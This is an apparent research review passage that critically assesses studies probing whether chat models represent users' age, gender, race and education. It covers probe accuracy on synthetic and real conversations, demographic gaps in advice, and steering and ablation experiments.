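Each $\bar{s}$ is an average log-odds over both topics. The default is part of all four averages, so it cancels. If the probe detects the topic, $B$ is 0 − 0 = 0. If it detects the word, $B$ is 4 − 4 = 0, and if it detects the user's gender, $B$ is 4 − 0 = 4. Real probes will probably give values between 0 and 4. With a gap of 4 for the user and 3 for the neighbour, $B$ would be 1, and three quarters of the probe's response to "I'm a woman" would come from the word alone.

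This design also lets a probe beat the text-only baseline by a wide margin. A linear classifier on word counts adds one weight for "woman" and another for "neighbour", so "woman" contributes the same amount whoever it describes, and $B$ is close to 0. Adding pairs of adjacent words as features doesn't help, because "a woman" occurs in both versions. To get a large $B$, a probe needs activations that connect the gender to the person.

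The experiment needs many requests for each topic and several wordings of each cue. Convergent validity then requires repeating it with the same probe and other cues: "I'm Emily" and "My neighbour is called Emily", or "I'm a nurse" and "My neighbour is a nurse", each with a male counterpart. If the probe detects what the model infers about the user, $B$ should be positive for all of these cues, though smaller for jobs than for statements, and the neighbour's name or job should have almost no effect. If a neighbour who is a nurse shifted the output of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes as much as a user who is one, their occupation results would be evidence about the word "nurse" rather than about a user model.

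## Tests on conversations written by real people

Researchers who write their own test messages can balance cues and topics, but the results don't show what a probe detects when real users ask a chatbot for help. Testing this requires text from people who have disclosed their age, gender or education. Chen and colleagues tested their probes on two such sources, Reddit comments and the conversations in their user study.

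### Reddit users and 19 volunteers

The comments came from PANDORA, a dataset whose creators labelled users' gender by reading their flairs, the short tags that Reddit users can display beside their names. It labels 1,727 users as men and 1,317 as women. Chen and colleagues put five comments from each user into a message to Llama-2-Chat and applied their gender probes without retraining them. The reading probe, applied after the added sentence about the user, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the control probe, applied at the end of the user's message, reached 0.70.

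With so many users, the margin of error is less than two percentage points, so the 0.85 is good evidence that a probe trained on invented men and women picks up something that also distinguishes real ones. The test doesn't show what that is, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations would transfer to Reddit equally well. People who put their gender in a flair may be unusually open about it, and a comment that starts "as a mother" is easy to classify. The result is not evidence about probes for age, education or socioeconomic status.

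The control probe's score of 0.70 bears more directly on whether a chatbot infers its user's attributes unprompted. But Chen and colleagues had trained that probe on requests for help, and most Reddit comments are not requests, so the unfamiliar kind of text may have lowered its score. Retraining it on half of the Reddit users and testing it on the other half would show whether it did. A rise to 0.85 would mean that the unfamiliar text explained the gap between the two probes, while a score still at 0.70 would mean that the added sentence accounted for much of the reading probe's success.

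In the user study, 19 people asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Chen and colleagues compared the dashboard's predictions with the age, gender and education each person reported. After six turns, the predictions were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

The participants were too alike for the 78% to mean much. All of them had a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the remaining two, who were over 35, were also under 65, everyone belonged to the "adult" class. As 11 of the 19 were women, a panel that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have scored

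$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{11}{19}\right) \approx 0.86$$

without reading a word.

The gap between men and women comes from only eight men and 11 women, and several turns from one person are not independent observations. Chen and colleagues warn that the difference may not be statistically significant. Only six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the probe misclassified three of them as male. One had asked for camping ideas, one had said that she enjoyed outdoor activities and one had said, "I don't own any dresses." These mistakes could come from a probe that responds to words and topics associated with men, or from an accurate probe of a chatbot that had itself inferred gender from stereotypes.

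### Two collections of chat logs

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, June 2026) presented a much larger test, using two collections of conversations between language models and paid participants who had reported their own attributes.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations used | 8,011 | 26,521 |
| Participants | 1,500 from 75 countries | 1,220 from India and the United States |
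| Attributes reported | 11, including age, gender, education, religion and English proficiency | age, gender, education, ethnicity and political stance |
| Choice of subject | free in 3,113 conversations, the participant's values in 2,460, something controversial in 2,438 | one of 560 set opening prompts in 19,981 conversations, free in the rest |

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token's vector at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each attribute, they trained one probe to distinguish all the classes and another to distinguish just two, with equal numbers of examples. The best macro F1 scores were about 0.40 with all classes and about 0.70 for the balanced pairs. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than both random guessing and always predicting the majority class, except for education on PRISM when all classes were included. English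 proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

These scores are far below the 0.91 to 0.98 that Chen and colleagues reported for synthetic conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on the real conversations, so a mismatch between synthetic training data and real test data cannot explain the gap. Several of the balanced pairs were also easy. For age on PRISM, the probe had to separate people aged 18 to 24 from people over 55, and for education, people with at most secondary schooling from people with graduate degrees.

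Even 0.70 may be too high. Weeber and colleagues report that each PRISM participant was asked for six conversations. If a participant's conversations appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score higher by recognising that person's favourite subjects.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a more capable model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes of each PRISM user from the conversation. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused for the rest, which were mostly about controversial subjects. The table gives micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every conversation has one label and one guess.

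| Attribute | Options | Kimi K2.6 | Random guessing | Always naming the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 2 | 0.704 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| Gender | 3 | 0.586 | 0.333 | 0.498 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 0.684 | 0.250 | 0.732 |
| Religion | 4 | 0.588 | 0.250 | 0.599 |
| Marital status | 4 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.593 |
| Age | 3 | 0.505 | 0.333 | 0.528 |
| Education | 3 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.597 |

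Kimi beat the last column only for English proficiency and gender. A guesser can fall short of that column and still have learned something about the users. For example, one that recognised half of the minority users but misclassified a quarter of the White users would score about 0.68 for ethnicity, and its guesses would be very informative. Kimi's guesses were less informative than that, since it tended to describe everyone as a young, unmarried White man with no religion and never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. The test may still understate what the model can do, because the researchers switched off its reasoning mode and asked for all seven attributes at once.

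### What predicts the advice

Chatbots' advice differs between groups of users, which is surprising if chatbots can barely tell who is writing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found such differences on PRISM. They placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The questions and their right answers were the same for every user. In some of these areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave significantly different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, although the largest salary gap was just over $400.

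Kearney and colleagues attribute the medical differences to "automatic and hidden implicit inferences of user identity". Their experiment cannot establish this, because they neither asked the language models about the users nor examined any activations. Their statistical models adjusted for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about something controversial, but not for its specific topic, so a difference between Black and White users could come from what they had talked about.

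Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the experiment with both collections, three models and 50 of the questions from each area. They also found many significant differences, but these were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the two most distinct groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. In the other areas, the gap averaged between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, or at most about one question in 50. Answers varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points elsewhere.

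The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found salary gaps of similar size. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes", while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded only the answer. Over thousands of conversations, a shift in that probability from 0.62 to 0.65 can be highly statistically significant without changing any answer. Kearney and colleagues had also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

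To find out what drives the larger differences between conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted regressions that predict a model's average advice after a conversation. The predictors were the user's attributes, the topic, and a long list of measures of style, including emotion, politeness, readability and length. With this many overlapping predictors, ordinary regression is unstable, so they used ElasticNet, which chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ to minimise

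$$\sum_{i} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j} |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_{j} \beta_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the advice after conversation $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. The two penalties pull the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero.

Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Talk of luxury travel raised the salaries that Llama recommended, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered them. The table shows the largest coefficients for salary.

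| Conversations | Model | Largest topic coefficient | Largest demographic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gemma 3 12B | $4,617 | $96 |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.1 8B | $4,218 | $84 |
| Community Alignment | Qwen3.6 27B | $2,754 | $76 |
| PRISM | Gemma 3 12B | $723 | $209 |
| PRISM | Llama 3.1 8B | $1,445 | $116 |
| PRISM | Qwen3.6 27B | $68 | $54 |

The two columns may not be on the same scale. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe the coefficients as standardised, so each should give the change in salary for one standard deviation of the predictor. No topic in the Community Alignment Dataset covers more than 233 conversations, so the standard deviation of a topic variable is about 0.1 at most. A standardised coefficient of $4,218 would then mean that one topic changes the salary by around $40,000, twice the largest salary difference between any two conversations.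 It is more plausible that $4,218 is the topic's unstandardised effect. On the standardised scale, that effect would be about $400 at most, still nearly five times Llama's largest demographic coefficient. On PRISM, where participants chose their own topics, the same conversion would make Gemma's topic and demographic coefficients about equal, and Qwen's topic coefficient would be smaller than its demographic one.

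Neplenbroek and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, without coefficients. They took pairs of PRISM users and calculated how far apart the salaries recommended to them were, depending on whether the two shared a topic and whether they shared a demographic group. These are Gemma's averages over all the attributes.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
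| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people in the same group and on the same topic are already $1,483 apart. The gap grows by $194 if their topics differ, but by only $25 if their groups differ instead. Neither the 22 broad topic clusters nor any single attribute therefore accounts for most of the variation.

The $25 also understates the difference between groups. Suppose that recommendations within each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, that two members of one group are $m$ apart on average, and that the group averages differ by $\delta$. For a small $\delta$, the average distance between members of different groups is approximately

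$$m + \frac{\delta^2}{\pi m}$$

With $m$ at $1,483, an extra $25 corresponds to a difference of about $340 between the group averages, and an extra $194 to about $950 between topics. On this rough calculation, topic matters about three times as much as group, compared with nearly eight times going by the raw figures.

### Topic as a proxy and as evidence

What people talk about depends partly on who they are. In PRISM, younger participants talked about job hunting more often, and conversations about job hunting led to lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that topics are partly proxies for demographic groups. To check this, they fitted the regressions with and without topic. Adding topic reduced the influence of the demographic predictors by 15.1%. This figure is the median change across attributes, averaged over 30 combinations of dataset, area and model.

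The results for each dataset fit this explanation poorly. If topics stood in for groups because people choose them, the reduction should be larger on PRISM, where participants had more choice. It averaged 8.7% on PRISM and 21.5% on the Community Alignment Dataset, where most conversations began with a prompt that the researchers assigned at random. With 560 prompts, some will go to one group more often than another by chance, and the penalties in ElasticNet can also shift when strong predictors enter the regression. Either could lower the demographic coefficients without any proxy effect. Even at face value, an average reduction of 15.1% across the two datasets leaves most of the demographic influence in place.

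A larger reduction would still be ambiguous, because a topic is also evidence about the user. Suppose a model recommends a lower salary after a conversation about job hunting. It may associate job hunting with modest pay, whoever is asking. Or it may infer from the job hunting that the user is young and recommend what it considers a young person's salary. Let $T$ be the topic, $S$ the other cues in the conversation, $R$ the model's representation of the user's age and $Y$ the advice. In the simplest linear version,

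$$R = \kappa T + \lambda S, \qquad Y = \tau T + \rho R$$

and substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y = (\tau + \rho\kappa)\,T + \rho\lambda\,S$$

A regression of advice on topic estimates the sum $\tau + \rho\kappa$, so it cannot separate the topic's direct effect ($\tau$) from its effect through an inference about the user ($\rho\kappa$). When the regression also includes the user's actual age, the coefficient on age can reflect only the part of the inference that rests on cues other than topic.

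Whether to adjust for topic therefore depends on which effect the researcher wants to measure. Topic mediates the effect of a user's age on the advice, because age influences the topic and the topic influences the advice. Adjusting for topic would remove part of that effect. But topic confounds the effect of the model's *representation* of age on the advice, because it influences both the representation and the advice. To measure this effect, the researcher has to adjust for topic and include the representation in the regression, for example as a probe's output. Neplenbroek and colleagues included the users' real attributes instead of the representation.

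Real attributes are a poor substitute when the model often misjudges people. If two groups are equally large, the model assigns a user to the right one with probability $a$, and its advice depends only on that assignment, then

$$\text{gap between real groups} = (2a - 1) \times \text{gap between assigned groups}$$

At an accuracy of 0.70, a $342 gap between real groups would imply a gap of about $855 between the people the model assumes belong to each group. At 0.60, the implied gap would be $1,710. Small differences between real groups can therefore occur even when the model's assumptions about users have a considerable effect on its answers, if those assumptions are often wrong.

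*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses regressions to predict a model's advice from the race that a cue signalled, the race that the model named when asked and the readability of the prompt. For GPT-5.2, the recommended salary differed by $1,239 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White, but by only $238 between users with Black and White cues. Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B showed smaller differences, but the difference was again larger for the race the model named than for the race the cue signalled. This pattern would be expected if a user model affected the advice. However, the regressions pool names, dialect, explicit statements and conversation histories, so they don't show that the pattern holds for histories alone. From histories, all three models identified fewer than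 2% of Black users as Black.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also told Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases from inferred or stated characteristics of the user. Across the PRISM attributes, the number of significant group differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions and from 15 to 14 for benefits, and stayed at 18 for salaries. If topics affected the advice directly, rather than through inferences about the user, this instruction would have little effect. The benefits and salary results are only weak evidence for that, since a model might be unable to suppress an inference on request.

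### Why scores fall on real conversations

Real users give weaker cues, which is probably the main reason for the fall. Chen and colleagues told their generators to make the attribute show. In half of the instructions for age, they asked for an exact number if the conversation mentioned the user's age, and in about a third of those for education, they suggested that the user might talk about a diploma or degree. The resulting conversations averaged 7.5 turns, while Kearney and colleagues report an average of 3.4 for PRISM. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that users very rarely state their attributes in either collection of real conversations.

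Data collection removed further cues. Community Alignment told participants to stay anonymous and leave out identifying information, and PRISM deleted such information afterwards. Both recruited people through data-labelling platforms to chat for research. Someone paid to discuss a controversial subject may reveal less than someone who wants help with a divorce.

Assigned topics seem less important. The best scores were about the same on PRISM, where participants had more choice, even though a set opening about haircuts or museums gives a probe less information. Most PRISM participants still had to discuss their values or something controversial, so comparing the 3,113 unguided conversations with the rest would be a better test.

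Macro F1 gives a rare class, such as widowed users, the same weight as a common one, so class imbalance can explain part of the 0.40, but not why balanced pairs reached only 0.70. The researchers balanced the pairs by discarding conversations from the larger class, which left less training data. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on synthetic data levelled off at 300 to 500 conversations per class, but weaker cues may require many more.

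Model size is unlikely to explain the poor guesses. Gemma 3 12B is about as large as the Llama-2-Chat model that Chen and colleagues probed, and Kimi also guessed poorly despite being more capable than either.

According to Neplenbroek and colleagues' summary of research on social media posts, fine-tuned classifiers, linear probes on the older model BERT and prompted chat models can all infer people's attributes from their posts at above-chance rates, and the chat models come close to human performance. Student essays reveal less about their writers, and English proficiency is again easier to infer than gender. In the Reddit test, a probe for gender reached 0.85 from five comments, so the comments must contain enough information for at least that score.

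That figure is too high as an estimate for chat logs. Many of the PANDORA users' comments exceed 100 words, and people on Reddit often write about themselves, whereas a question about travel to a museum may contain nothing personal. The most direct way to get an estimate for chat logs would be to have people read a few hundred PRISM conversations and guess the users' attributes. A probe that scored 0.70 on a balanced pair would be recovering nearly everything a person can if the readers scored 0.72, but missing a great deal if they scored 0.90.

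### What a weak probe leaves open

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude from their probes' low scores that sociodemographics are "not clearly linearly represented in the model's internals". The scores do rule out a result like TalkTuner's for these conversations, since a dashboard built on such probes would be wrong about three times in ten even when choosing between only two dissimilar groups. But the low scores don't show that the models have no representation of the user.

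One reason is that the labels describe the user rather than the model's belief about the user. If Gemma mistook a 60-year-old job hunter for a recent graduate, a perfect probe of its belief would output "young", and the researchers would count that as an error. Holmov and colleagues used a model's own answers as labels and obtained scores of about 0.70 on natural conversations too, so changing the labels does not solve the problem. With those labels, however, the score measures how well the probe reads the model's belief, regardless of whether that belief is accurate.

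Like the control probes of Chen and colleagues, these probes read the last token of a conversation, without an added question about the user. They may miss evidence about age that the model keeps at earlier tokens, where the user mentioned a school or a pension, and combines only when a question requires it. On Reddit, the probe that followed an added sentence scored 15 points higher than the one that did not. Running the same comparison on PRISM would show whether the information is missing or located elsewhere. A linear probe would also miss information that takes a more complex probe to extract.

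A positive control would show whether the method could have found a representation. The researchers could insert "I'm 62" or "I'm 19" into an early turn of some PRISM conversations, train a new probe in the same way and check whether it recovers the stated age from the last token. They could then replace the statements with weaker cues, such as a mention of grandchildren or of an exam, to find where the probe stops working. If the probe failed even on the explicit statements, its failure on ordinary conversations would be weak evidence about the model.

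The comparison also lacks a text-only baseline, since Neplenbroek and colleagues compared their probes only with random guessing and the majority class. Synthetic conversations left probes almost no room to outperform word-count classifiers because, as Garg points out, those conversations were designed to make the label visible. Real conversations may leave more room. If a word-count classifier trained on the same PRISM conversations scored 0.60 on a pair where the probe scores 0.70, the model would be adding information beyond the word counts. If the classifier scored 0.80, the text would contain information that the probe failed to find at the last token.

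## Interventions that test whether the model uses the attribute

A probe can read an attribute from a model's activations even if the attribute plays no part in the model's answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, showed this for linguistic properties that a model's task did not require. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that probes can decode. They removed grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt word prediction. Garg therefore treats the text-only baseline as a check to run before any intervention.

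Suppose a user asks for help with a retirement party, an age probe outputs "older adult" and the chatbot recommends a venue with step-free access. Researchers can ask three different questions about the probe's direction:

- Can it change answers? They steer, pushing the activations towards "older adult" or "adolescent" to see whether the advice follows.
- Do answers need it? They ablate, deleting the direction to see whether the step-free venue disappears.
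- Does a natural cue act through it? They replace the retirement party with a birthday party, measure how the advice changes, and repeat the comparison with the probe's reading held constant. This is a mediation analysis.

A positive answer to one question does not answer the others. Steering along a direction can change the model's output even if activations in ordinary conversations never vary enough along that direction to affect the output. Ablating a direction can leave the output unchanged because the model has a second copy of the information.

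### Steering the TalkTuner chatbot

Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat-13B by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to its activations,

$$h' = h + N\hat{v}$$

with a strength $N$ of 8. They did this at layers 20 to 29, at the last token, and repeated it for each new token until the answer was complete. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" for gender. The chatbot answered every question twice, steered towards opposite classes, and GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the classes. Guessing would succeed half the time.

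| Attribute | Classes compared | Control probe (95% interval) | Reading probe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | older adult, adolescent | 1.00 (0.89–1.00) | 0.90 (0.74–0.97) |
| Gender | female, male | 0.93 (0.79–0.98) | 0.80 (0.63–0.90) |
| Education | college, some schooling | 1.00 (0.89–1.00) | 0.87 (0.70–0.95) |
| Socioeconomic status | high, low | 0.97 (0.83–0.99) | 0.93 (0.79–0.98) |

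The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the number of successes. The 0.93 for gender is 28 questions out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.79, which is still far above guessing. These directions can change the chatbot's answers.

It is less clear how much the interventions change the chatbot's answers, because GPT-4 only had to tell two answers apart. One answer steered towards "adolescent" opens with "Hey there!", and its "older adult" counterpart with "Good day!". A judge could match that pair from the greetings, even if the advice was the same. Other interventions changed the content. Asked how to get to Hawaii from Los Angeles, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

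The choice of questions also makes the intervention more likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues chose questions where the attribute might matter, and some almost assume it, including one about staying independent "as I age" and one about shaving facial hair. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the attribute would affect ordinary requests. The users in this test also give hardly any cues about the attribute, so the test cannot show that a cue in a conversation would change the activations in the same way as the intervention.

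Some of the directions seem to encode more than the attribute they are labelled with. When steered towards "some schooling", the chatbot explained molecular biology as a delivery boy taking a message from a "big kid" to a "little kid", and explained supply and demand with toys. These explanations suit a child rather than an adult who left school early. The likely cause is the training data, because the generators were told that this class meant elementary school, middle school or pre-high school. GPT-4 judged only education, so an education direction that mostly encoded childhood would still score 1.00. Asking GPT-4 to judge the user's age from the same pairs would show how much the education and age directions overlap.

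In their table of success rates, Chen and colleagues compare the control probes only with the reading probes. Steering with a random direction of the same length would be a useful additional comparison, but probably a weak test. If random directions didn't affect the attribute, GPT-4 would match the resulting answers correctly about half the time. A direction for a topic or writing style would be a harder test. A researcher could subtract the average activation on texts about homework from the average on texts about pensions, with no users involved, and steer with the difference. If GPT-4 matched those answers to "older adult" and "adolescent" as reliably as it matches the control probes' answers, the steering results would not be evidence of a user model.

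### Why the weaker reader steers better

The control probes classified users slightly less accurately than the reading probes but steered better on all four attributes. For any single attribute, 30 questions are too few to be sure of the difference. Over all 120 questions, steering succeeded on 117 with the control probes and 105 with the reading probes. Even in the least favorable case, where no question failed with both kinds of probe, an exact test on the paired results gives a p-value below 0.01, so the difference is probably real.

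One reason accuracy and steering can diverge is that the best direction for telling two groups apart is usually not the direction in which they differ. For two groups with normally distributed activations and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights

$$\theta \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group averages. Take an invented model with two activations. The first is higher by 1 for women than for men. The second records formality and has the same average in both groups. Within each group, both have a variance of 1 and they correlate at 0.9. The best weights are then proportional to (1, −0.9). The classifier subtracts formality because doing so cancels noise in the first activation. But steering with those weights lowers formality almost as much as it raises the gender signal, although women and men are equally formal in this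 example.

This applies to both kinds of probe, so it does not explain why one steers better. The difference might arise because, as Chen and colleagues propose, the reading probes learned only the task of naming an attribute. A direction that partly represents that the chatbot is about to write "female" is of little use for steering an answer about shoes. If this explanation is right, the reading direction should be better than the other when the chatbot has to name the attribute, at changing the word that follows "I think the gender of this user is".

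The comparison may also have favoured the control probes. Chen and colleagues chose the layers and the strength using a few separate questions, then moved the activations the same distance along the reading direction. If they tuned these settings with the control probes, the reading probes may have needed different layers.

### Pushes that no ordinary conversation makes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered their models along a gender, class or race direction while asking them to guess whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan, or whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. They asked each question 100 times at every steering strength. As they increased the strength, the guesses moved from one option to the other. They conclude that the models rely on these representations for at least some tasks.

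The results support a causal link between the directions and the guesses, but the options in each pair are words strongly associated with the two classes. A direction that made women's names more likely in any context would change the guess from "Max" to "Luna" without representing the user's gender. A control question could ask whether the user's neighbour is called Luna or Max. If steering changed that answer just as easily, the direction would relate to female names in general.

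The final step of a language model shows how this can happen. The model multiplies the last vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each word in its vocabulary. Ignoring a rescaling step, a push just before that point gives

$$W_U(h + N\hat{v}) = W_U h + N\,W_U\hat{v}$$

so every word's score changes by a fixed amount that does not depend on the conversation. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, calculated $W_U\hat{v}$ for the directions of race probes on three open models. The words with the largest values included "Asian", "Chinese" and "Korean" for one group and "Mexico" and "Salvador" for another. Adding such a direction near the end of the network would promote those words whoever the user was. The layers that Chen and colleagues steered lie further from the output, so later layers can still transform the push, but part of it may pass straight through.

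Hu and colleagues used clinical notes that either state a patient's race or only mention a language or country. On Llama 3.1, the words associated with Black patients were "black", "African" and "Afro" when the notes stated race, but "Haiti", "Caribbean" and "Bahamas" when they only mentioned a language or country. Steering with these two versions of the attribute could therefore promote different words. The notes describe patients rather than the person writing to a chatbot, so they are evidence about race-related language and not about user models.

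Steering can also move activations outside their normal range. Because the residual stream carries forward what is added at each layer, adding vectors of length 8 in similar directions at ten layers could shift it by nearly 80. If activations for older adults and adolescents typically differed by 5 along that direction in real conversations, the shift would be nearly 16 times the natural difference. Researchers could report the natural difference beside the steering strength they used, and check whether a shift the size of the natural difference still changes the answers.

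### Removing a property

Ablation avoids part of this problem because it takes a signal away instead of adding one. For a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, the simplest version is

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}\cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

which sets the activations' component along that direction to zero. Elazar and colleagues called their procedure amnesic probing. They trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe could recover the property. They also deleted the same number of random directions, since any large deletion might harm the model.

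Abhinav Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that deleting a probe's direction is an unreliable way to remove a property, because it relies on the probe to represent that property. They proved that a probe is likely to use unrelated features even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction can then leave some of the property in place and remove other information.

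The invented model with gender and formality shows both failures. The best linear probe identifies gender with 87% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction reduces a new probe's accuracy only to 60%, because part of the difference between women and men lies outside that direction. A second round reduces accuracy to 50%, but the model had only two dimensions, so deleting both erases formality along with gender. If the chatbot's answers then changed, the researcher could not tell whether they had depended on gender or formality.

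LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if all classes have the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. This solves the incomplete removal in the example, but the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The later layers of a language model are non-linear and might still use what remains. LEACE also removes whatever else differs between the labelled classes, so if older users in the training data talk about pensions, it removes information about pensions along with age.

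### Deleting demographic cues from film recommendations

The closest study to an ablation test of user attributes concerns film recommendations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write conversations in which the user hints at a race, gender or age without stating it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or asking about playground games. Each conversation is paired with a neutral one that covers the same topics in the same order. At the end, the user asks for five films. The study used 50 matched pairs for each of nine groups and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

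Yan and colleagues measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral conversation, and what share of the five films GPT-4o associated with the group the cues suggested. Cues for a Black user and for a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for a White user changed them in none.

For each pair, the researchers subtracted the neutral conversation's activations from the cued conversation's. Larger differences usually went with larger changes in the share of Black-associated films recommended, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.85. This pattern would arise if the signal affected the recommendations, but also if more distinctive cues independently increased both the activation differences and the changes in recommendations.

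They then tested the link by deleting a direction on three of the models. The conversations in this test combined two kinds of cue, such as race and age, and the direction was the average difference for one of them. They used the formula

$$h' = h - \alpha(\hat{v}\cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

with strengths $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5. Only $\alpha = 1$ is an exact deletion. At $\alpha = 5$, the component along $\hat{v}$ becomes −4 times its original value, which amounts to steering away from the cue. In seven of 18 cases, some strength significantly reduced the share of associated films. The table compares those reductions with the effect of exact deletion in the same cases. An asterisk marks a significant reduction.

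| Model | Cues in the conversation | Direction removed | Exact deletion | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | race and gender | gender | −0.009 | −0.169* |
| Qwen3 8B | race and age | race | −0.059* | −0.130* |
| Qwen3 8B | race and gender | race | −0.019* | −0.092* |
| Mistral 7B | gender and age | gender | −0.005 | −0.039* |
| Llama 3 8B | race and gender | race | −0.017 | −0.030* |
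| Qwen3 8B | gender and age | gender | +0.018 | −0.030* |
| Mistral 7B | gender and age | age | −0.011* | −0.024* |

The largest reduction, 0.169, is almost one film per list of five, but exact deletion hardly changed the same recommendations. Most of these results are therefore evidence that the direction can affect answers, but not that the answers depend on it. The best evidence of dependence comes from the race direction in Qwen3 8B. Deleting it reduced the share of race-associated films by 0.059, or about three films across ten lists of five. In a separate run, deleting it again lowered the share, by 0.060, while a random push of matching size raised it by 0.009.

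Exact deletion may underestimate how much the models rely on a cue. Yan and colleagues intervened at only two to six layers per dimension, so later layers may have restored some of the signal from earlier tokens. The results for Llama fit this possibility. Telling Llama to ignore demographics reduced gender- and age-associated films by 0.054 to 0.076, but ablation did not reduce them at any strength. The instruction may have worked through parts of the model that the ablation missed, or it may have made Llama choose more generic films.

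To test whether different cues share a representation, Yan and colleagues computed a second set of directions from conversations in which users stated their group, then removed those directions from conversations that contained only hints. The recommended plots moved away from what the cue alone would produce in all nine combinations of model and cue pair. This should not have happened if hints and statements had nothing in common inside the model. But the effect was often much smaller than with directions learned from hints. For race on Qwen3 8B when age cues were also present, it was 0.053 instead of 0.306. The test also used the best strength in each case, and the researchers found that large random pushes change the plots somewhat too.

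Another result suggests that most of the signal is specific to the individual conversation. When a conversation had two kinds of cue, the activation difference was close to a weighted sum of the differences for each kind alone, with a fit of 0.646 on a scale where 1 is exact. The fit fell to 0.095 when the two single-cue differences came from another conversation about the same groups. In terms of squared length, the share explained by the weighted sum fell from roughly 87% to 18%. If the cues mainly activated a common representation of a Black or a female user, the differences from another conversation should have fitted much better. A shared component could still exist and affect the films, but it would be a small part of the cues' effect on the activations.

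Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate an abstract representation of the user from the content of the cue. A chatbot that has just discussed Kwanzaa may recommend a film about Black culture because it fits the theme of the conversation. In that case, removing the direction would remove the theme. As with gender cues, it would help to have a neighbour celebrate Kwanzaa instead of the user in half of the conversations. If the neighbour's celebration changed the recommendations as much as the user's did, and the same ablation removed both changes, the direction would encode the theme.

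### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

A model may use one mechanism to recognise a demographic group and another to produce stereotypes about it. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The recognition tasks were to label 400 first names by race or gender. The stereotyping tasks were to label 41 professions the same way, although no such label is right for a profession. Another task was to match professions with levels of education.

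Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected some features for their estimated effect on the output (attribution) and others for their correlation with a demographic label. They then set the top 100 features per layer to zero and measured accuracy on names and how far the labels for professions were from an even split. For the latter they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for an even split.

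| Features removed | Change in accuracy on names | Change in stereotyping of professions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Race of names, by attribution | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race of professions, by correlation | −14.5% | little change |

Shan and Mueller conclude that recognition and stereotyping rely on independent mechanisms. The race results support a partial separation, since stereotyping fell by a third while the model recognised names almost as well as before. The gender results are weaker evidence, because removing the features left the labels for nearly all professions unchanged, so it is unsurprising that recognition also survived.

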